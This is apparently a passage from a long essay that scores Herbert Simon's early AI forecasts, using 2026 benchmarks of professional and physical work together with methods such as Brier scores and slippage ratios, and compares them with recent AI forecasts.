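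OpenAI's GDPval is the test closest to Simon's claim, because it samples many occupations. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). The occupations include film editors, social workers, real estate agents and shipping clerks. For each task, experts compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional and choose the better one. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 per cent of these comparisons. An updated result for the best model was about 74 per cent.

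This would have astonished the critics of the 1960s, but it falls short of "any work" in two ways. First, a model that can match a professional on one task may not match him on a whole job. If a job consists of five tasks and the model has a 0.709 probability of matching him on each, independently of the others, it matches him on all five only about 18 per cent of the time. This calculation understates the models' abilities in one respect, because work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Second, GDPval tests only the part of a job that produces a document, a spreadsheet or another file. A social worker writes reports, but she also visits families at home and decides whether a child is safe there.

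The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, each model can run commands on a computer and browse the web, and graders compare two models' results without knowing which model produced which. The comparisons give each model a rating like a chess player's. In *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. By the formula for chess ratings, a lead of nine points means winning about 51 per cent of comparisons, so these three are practically equal. But the ratings compare models only with one another, so higher ratings would not show how much more human work the models can do.

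Longer tasks are a better test of whether a machine can do a job. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, in which models use ordinary office software to attempt tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take professionals several hours. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has the best score, 75.5 per cent, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, followed by Opus 5.5 at 73.5 per cent. A junior banker who failed one assignment in four would soon be dismissed, but the models are much faster and cheaper than a junior banker.

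On 2 November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored only 12 per cent on a harder set of tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and materials science. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. It also reported that fourteen specialist firms had helped to write the 206 tasks.

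| Test | Work covered | What the score means | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Share of comparisons won or tied against professionals | 70.9% in December 2025, later about 74% |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | GDPval's 220 public tasks | Rating against other models | 1866 |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | Score on the tasks | 75.5% |
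| GDPx | 206 specialist tasks in eleven fields | Score on the tasks | 12% on 2 November 2026 |

The gap between 75.5 and 12 per cent comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Kan and colleagues wanted the most valuable and difficult work, and think that basing a test on shares of the economy leads to the wrong tasks. They may be right if the aim is to see which model is ahead. Breadth matters more for Simon's forecast, because he said "any work". GDPx is still relevant because chip design and biology are work too, and on a strict reading, one kind of work that machines can't do is enough to make the forecast false. Simon claimed that for every job there would be a machine able to do it, not that machines would equal one person, so it doesn't matter that no single person could do most of the tasks in GDPx either.

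Kan and colleagues also write that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models. For those tasks, whether a machine can do the work no longer decides who does it, as Simon expected in 1960. Professional work done on a computer may be the first large area in which his argument about comparative advantage gets a real test.

### Work with the hands

None of these four tests involves physical work. In November 2026 Claude did much of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in December no machine could go to an unfamiliar house, find a leaking pipe behind a wall and repair it. Nor could any machine rewire an old building or change a newborn's diaper, which Levy and Murnane chose in 2004 as a task best left to a person. These jobs alone make Simon's forecast false as of December 2026.

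Machines have made progress in physical work. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities and turn left across traffic every day, so one of Levy and Murnane's two best examples no longer holds. Companies have also shown robots folding laundry and clearing tables. A prototype is enough for a forecast about capability, so these demonstrations count, but only for the tasks shown, and folding towels in one laundry room does not establish that a robot can clean a hotel.

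Simon's 1983 explanation for the slow progress in robotics still explains much of it. He named three engineering problems: recognizing what is in front of the machine, building hands that are both strong and light, and reducing the inertia of moving parts. Computers have since become far better at recognition. Faster computers help little with an arm that is too heavy to stop quickly, and Simon expected mechanical engineers and materials specialists, rather than AI researchers, to do most of the work of solving the inertia problem.

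Langlois also gives an evolutionary reason. Human bodies and brains evolved to cross rough ground and to recognize and grasp objects, but not to do arithmetic, so taking an egg out of a refrigerator feels easier than long division. As a result, people tend to underestimate how much a machine needs in order to do manual work, and to be too impressed when it does something they learned at school.

Language models have widened the gap between machines' intellectual and physical skills. They learned from text, and people have written a great deal about law and mathematics but very little about how hard to grip a wet glass. Levy and Murnane quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this kind of knowledge: "We can know more than we can tell." A machine can learn such skills by practicing, but practice with real objects is slow, and mistakes break things.

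Simon therefore had the order right. He wrote in 1960 that machines were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs than from duplicating the brain's problem solving, which is still true 66 years later. But he expected the brain to take at most ten years and everything else about ten more. The slippage ratio for "any work" is already at least 3.3 (66 years against a forecast of 20), and it is still growing because machines cannot yet do the work of plumbers, electricians and nurses. It is lower than the ratio for the brain alone only because he set a later deadline for it. The ratio for the brain would be 6.6 if the models of 2026 count as having duplicated human problem solving, but a score of 12 per cent on specialist tasks is a good reason to think that they have not quite done so.

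## How to score a forecast that came true late

### Simon's tally and two others

Simon never accepted that the 1957 forecasts had gone badly. When Stewart brought up AI researchers' rosy predictions in 1994, Simon replied "Starting with mine" and went through all four. By his count, three had come true within the ten years and only chess was late. Stewart asked whether he ever admitted being wrong. Simon said he did it all the time, "But on these things I wasn't wrong," though he made an exception for chess when Stewart reminded him of it.

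Simon was just as pleased with the predictions four years later, after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. William Rapaport had asked him where the chess prediction first appeared in print. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon gives the reference and calls the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He adds that in the equivalent position he would make them again, "and for the same reasons", and jokes about himself that "some people never seem to learn".

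Gregory Sullivan reached a less flattering result in October 1997, in the post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, although he ignored the deadline and accepted near matches. A strict tally at the deadline finds no hits at all:

| Forecast | Simon in 1994 | Sullivan in 1997, ignoring the deadline | Strict reading, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Missed by a factor of four | Arguably came true in 1997 | No |
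| Theorem | Came true on time | Closest match is the Robbins proof of 1996 | No |
| Music | Came true on time | Could not think of a match | No |
| Psychology | Came true on time, apart from a quibble over "most" | Not easy to assess | No |

Chess is the only one of the four forecasts that Simon agreed came true late. He counted the other three as hits, while a strict judge using the same deadline counts no hits at all. Lateness does not explain this difference, which arises because Simon had loosened the wording of those three forecasts. No scoring rule can settle the disagreement, because a judge has to decide whether an event fits the forecast before scoring it.

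### Pass or fail at the deadline

The simplest rule is to mark each forecast right or wrong on the day it falls due. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, does this with two of Simon's forecasts, marking the one about chess as falsified in 1968 and the one about work as falsified in 1985. Its chess entry wrongly states that Deep Blue took the world title in 1997, but gives the forecast no credit for this.

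This rule is fair to the extent that Simon and Newell picked the deadline themselves, and it leaves no room for excuses. But it gives the chess forecast, which on a lenient reading came true 29.5 years late, the same zero as a forecast that misses by a week or never comes true. It also scores a hesitant guess the same as a confident claim.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of an event scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For several forecasts, the score is the average. These are the scores for the four 1957 forecasts at different levels of confidence:

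| Forecasts that came true on time | 90% sure of each | 70% sure | 50% sure | 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (strict tally) | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Two | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Three (Simon's tally) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

A forecaster who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, so one with real knowledge should score lower. If he is 90 per cent sure of each forecast, more than 70 per cent of them must come true for him to do that, which means at least three out of four. Even on Simon's own count, the four forecasts would have scored only slightly better than 0.25. On the strict count, their score was more than three times as high, and so much worse.

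Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so every score in the table depends on an assumed one. They wrote "will" in each forecast without hedging, which supports assuming 90 per cent. But Simon introduced the forecasts as predictions he was "willing to make", which supports a lower figure, since a person could say that of a bet he expected to win six times in ten. At 60 per cent, the strict tally gives 0.36, less than half the penalty at 90 per cent. If none of the four came true, any probability above 50 per cent scores worse than a coin toss, and people don't usually predict things they think are unlikely.

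Others in the field did state their uncertainty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, that it was "odds on" that "a really useful artificial brain" would come within a century, and that if it did, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That range, about 13 to 30 years, ended in 1989 and was too early, but a reader can see roughly how sure he was.

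If Simon and Newell had written "ten years, multiplied or divided by four" for chess, their range would have been two and a half to forty years, and Deep Blue would have won with six months to spare. That forecast would have been correct but not much use to anyone deciding in 1957 whether to pay for chess research. As Minsky remembered it, John McCarthy gave an even wider range, expecting an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years".

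### Scoring the length of the delay

A Brier score calculated at the deadline, like a pass-or-fail grade, doesn't measure how late the event happened. To account for the delay, a judge needs to know how likely the forecaster thought the event was in each year, not just by the tenth year. The simplest assumption is that the chance stays constant from year to year until the event happens.

Suppose Simon and Newell thought it as likely as not that a computer would be champion within ten years. That is a chance of about 6.7 per cent a year. The probability that it still hasn't happened is 50 per cent after ten years, 25 per cent after twenty, and so on, halving every decade. If they were 90 per cent sure, the yearly chance is about 21 per cent, and the probability shrinks to a tenth of its size every decade. The calculation needs only the slippage ratio:

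chance of waiting at least this long = 0.5^(slippage ratio) if 50% sure, or 0.1^(slippage ratio) if 90% sure

| Forecast | Slippage ratio | Chance if 50% sure at the deadline | Chance if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, counting Deep Blue | 3.95 | 6% | 0.01% |
| Theorem, counting the Robbins conjecture | 3.9 | 7% | 0.01% |
| Any work a man can do | 3.3 so far | 10% | 0.05% |
| Music, on the strict reading | 6.9 so far | 0.8% | 1 in 8 million |

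If Simon and Newell meant only that a computer chess champion by 1967 was as likely as not, the chance of having to wait until Deep Blue in 1997 was about 6 per cent, roughly that of tossing four tails in a row, and the delay could have been bad luck. If they meant 90 per cent, the chance was one in 9,000, which is too small to put down to luck, so they were badly wrong about how fast the research would go.

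A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, because no program of 1958 could have beaten the world champion, while Deep Blue came fairly close in 1996. A forecaster who expects steady progress should put most of his probability near one date, which would make a thirty-year delay more surprising than the table suggests. The delay would be less surprising to a forecaster who suspected that the whole approach might fail and so allowed for a very long wait, but the speech shows no sign of that suspicion.

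A cruder way to reward a near miss is to give full marks if the event happens on time and divide the marks by the slippage ratio if it happens late. Simon's chess forecast would then earn about a quarter of the marks. But someone who had said "within a hundred years" in 1957 would get full marks, despite allowing about 60 years too many, while Simon allowed about 30 too few. This rule encourages forecasters to pick distant deadlines. It is better to measure how many times too short or too long the forecast was. Simon's ten years were four times too short, and the hundred years would have been two and a half times too long.

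### Right direction, and nearer than "never"

The best reason to give Simon and Newell some credit is that they were right about what machines could do when many people doubted it. Dreyfus, for example, had ruled out significant progress on chess by digital computers. That progress came, so it seems perverse to score Simon below him.

Whether he does score below such a person depends on when the judge looks. In November 1967, someone who had said "never" had a perfect Brier score, and the same was true every year until 1997. Since then he has been wrong every year. One way to combine the years is to ask on each anniversary of the speech whether a computer has yet beaten the champion in a match, score each forecaster's probability for that date, and average the 69 scores from 1958 to 2026. These are the results, using the constant yearly chance from before:

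| What the forecaster thought in 1957 | Average score for chess |
|---|---|
| 90% sure of it within ten years | 0.48 |
| It will never happen | 0.43 |
| 50% sure of it within ten years | 0.29 |
| No idea, so 50% every year | 0.25 |
| 50% sure of it within forty years | 0.12 |

If Simon was 90 per cent sure, his score is still slightly worse than that of someone who said "never", and will remain so until about 2029. If he was 50 per cent sure, his score is much better. So the argument that he was nearer the truth than the people who said "never" is sound if he was modestly confident and weak if he was very confident. It also sets a low standard, because few critics ruled out a machine chess champion entirely, and someone who expected one in about forty years would have scored better than all of them.

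### Forecasts meant to spur people on

Simon's other defence, which he gave to Hans Berliner, was that such predictions "galvanized the field". In the memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki, Berliner adds that Simon cared about making progress and was content to let people judge later how scientific this had been.

Forecasts can arguably be judged by what they lead people to do. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that accuracy is desirable but not necessarily required for a successful forecast, partly because nobody can tell in advance whether a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known. Near the end of his life, at a symposium in October 2000, Simon similarly said that people are part of the future, so "our task isn't to predict it. It is to design it." *Machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work*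 (2016) quotes this remark and an interview by Byron Spice of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, in which Simon says he is less interested in forecasting than in the decisions that would put technology to good use.

If the forecasts were a spur, their success depends on whether they spurred anyone, and the evidence for that is thin. The forecast made Berliner laugh, and it was Greenblatt's work at MIT that encouraged him to write a chess program in his spare time at IBM. Simon then helped by suggesting that he visit Carnegie Mellon, where Berliner became a graduate student in 1969. Gobet names Berliner's later program HITECH as the best example of a top chess program that used Simon's ideas, in this case about recognizing patterns. George Baylor says that Simon hired him as a student to work on chess machines, sent him to Amsterdam to help translate de Groot's book on how chess players think,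 and would have liked him to stay with chess for his doctorate. Simon moved computer chess forward by finding talented people and giving them work, which he could have done without naming a date.

A forecast that spurs research can also do harm. According to Muehlhauser, researchers became more guarded during the 1970s because they remembered how far the early forecasts had overshot. In 1984 a panel of senior AI researchers warned that expectations had again risen too high and might end "in disaster", which they called an AI winter. Nobody can say how much of this wariness was due to Simon, since Minsky, Good and others had also made bold forecasts.

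The defence is also hard to reconcile with Simon's other claims. Nobody checks the accuracy of a coach who tells his team they will win, because he is encouraging them. But Simon counted three hits out of four in his own forecasts and called the result successful futurology. He was asking for credit as a forecaster, so the usual standards apply.

### Why lateness should cost something

A forecast without a date will almost certainly come true eventually if the event is possible. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century and a 99 per cent chance within five centuries. Giving a late forecast full credit means ignoring its date, and almost any enthusiast could have made the same forecast without one.

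Simon and Newell's chess forecast contained two claims that should be scored separately: that a computer could be chess champion, and that one would be by 1967. The first deserves some credit because, as Simon's supporters could fairly argue, people in 1957 disputed whether it was possible. Shannon also expected great things of heuristic programming, but he set no ten-year deadline for a champion. Simon and Newell therefore earn about as much credit as Shannon for seeing that machines could do these things, but the deadline they added was wrong.

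How the forecast came true matters too, because Simon told Rapaport he would make the forecasts again "for the same reasons". He had based them on the progress of heuristic programs, so Deep Blue's victory is little evidence for his reasoning if Deep Blue was a different kind of program.

Simon's own view of this is hard to determine. Gobet recalled that Simon was disappointed by a win through brute force, but in the interview with Spice, Simon said that the champion program "certainly does not do it by brute force" and credited a combination of speed and "just a load of chess knowledge". He also told Spice that he would not claim it played "in a humanoid way". The two accounts may both be accurate, since Simon could have been disappointed by how little the program resembled human thinking and still have objected when others called it mindless.

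Most of the other events that might count as late hits also came from methods Simon and Newell didn't expect. Suno's songs and the mathematical results of 2026 don't depend on rules of thumb that a programmer took from watching people think. EQP, however, searched selectively among equations when it proved the Robbins conjecture, so the case that a forecast came true for roughly the expected reason is stronger for the theorem than for chess.

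Success by another method still supports Simon's belief that machines can think, but it doesn't support his ten-year estimate, because that estimate was for heuristic programs.

### What five forecasts from one circle can show

The five failed forecasts are closer to one failure counted five times. Simon made them all within about three years, four of them with Newell, and all five assumed that heuristic programs would keep improving quickly. This matters because people often cite the forecasts as a reason to discount what AI researchers predict today. If AI forecasters are right half the time and their forecasts are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 32. If the forecasts all depend on the same assumption and fail together, the chance is 1 in 2, so the five misses are little evidence that AI forecasters are right less than half the time.

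Simon and Newell's forecasts are famous partly because they failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has categories for falsified and open forecasts but none for those that came true, so it only counts a forecast as settled if it failed. It even includes a statement attributed to Minsky in 1970, that a machine would have average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the magazine article it comes from.

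In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only five from the earliest AI scientists. Many of the others came from a close-knit group of futurists or from one series of interviews. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample, and suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists supports him. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent more than 50. By then most of the field was more cautious than Simon had been, although they had also had five years to think about the failure of the 1957 forecasts.

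Larger samples of technology forecasts are a better guide. In 1967, the year the chess forecast fell due, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that judges found fewer than half of them good and timely. But about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. So people in the 1960s did not always expect too much of computers. However, Kahn and Wiener allowed 33 years, and most of the innovations they forecast were less ambitious than a machine that could do any job.

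In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features that might make a forecast more accurate. Only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference. An earlier study for the US Defense Department by Carie Mullins, one of the same researchers, found that extrapolating measured trends gave more accurate dates than asking for opinions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The 1957 forecasts were opinions about a fairly distant date, so both their method and their time horizon made them less likely to be accurate.

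In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have not been very effective, and suggest that it worked because chess has a widely accepted measure of skill. Simon and Newell could not have used this method in 1957 because no chess program had a rating yet. Russell and Norvig were also forecasting only two years ahead. In 1994 Simon made a three-year forecast, apparently without drawing a graph, and was off by six months.

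### Recent forecasts that expected too little

The most direct test of whether AI forecasters are still too optimistic is to score recent forecasts, and the writer Benjamin Todd did this in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were also too slow. These are some of his cases:

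| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
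| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row expected to wait about 29 years and waited 21 months, so their forecast was about 17 times too long. Simon's chess forecast was four times too short. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 29 years implies a probability of about 4 per cent that the event comes within 21 months. The researchers' error is then about as surprising as Simon's, if he was 50 per cent sure of his forecast. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. His Brier score for that question is 0.86, slightly worse than the 0.81 for each of the 1957 forecasts at 90 per cent. He called his number "woefully off", but he had published one, and Simon had not.

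The heads of AI companies now most resemble Simon in 1957, since they too are forecasting the progress of systems they build. Todd found that they were the main group to err on the optimistic side, but only slightly. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18, a slippage ratio between 1 and 3. He also reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, for a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4. A reader who had learned from the chess forecast to multiply every AI timeline by four would therefore have done badly, turning the companies' six months into two years and the researchers' 29 years into more than a century.

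A different selection of forecasts looks less accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked only one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest. It also gives no credit for forecasts that come true late, so a six-month forecast that takes a year counts as a miss, though Todd's rule would treat it as close to correct.

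Todd's results cover only a short period and consist largely of test scores and revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy, which are closer to the subject of Simon's forecast about work. Todd explains that his early forecasts were too low because he guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, which he wasn't sure would last. Simon had faced a similar choice with fifteen months of progress to go on, and he wrongly assumed that the fast start would continue. Neither case gives a general rule for how far to trust a short run of rapid progress.

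*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says the field still has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities are reliable. It found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work in the 2030s. If that is right, and such AI would also satisfy Simon's "any work", his 1960 forecast will have a slippage ratio between 3.5 and 4, similar to the ratio for chess. In the main survey of AI researchers, the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which would make Simon's ratio 4.35.
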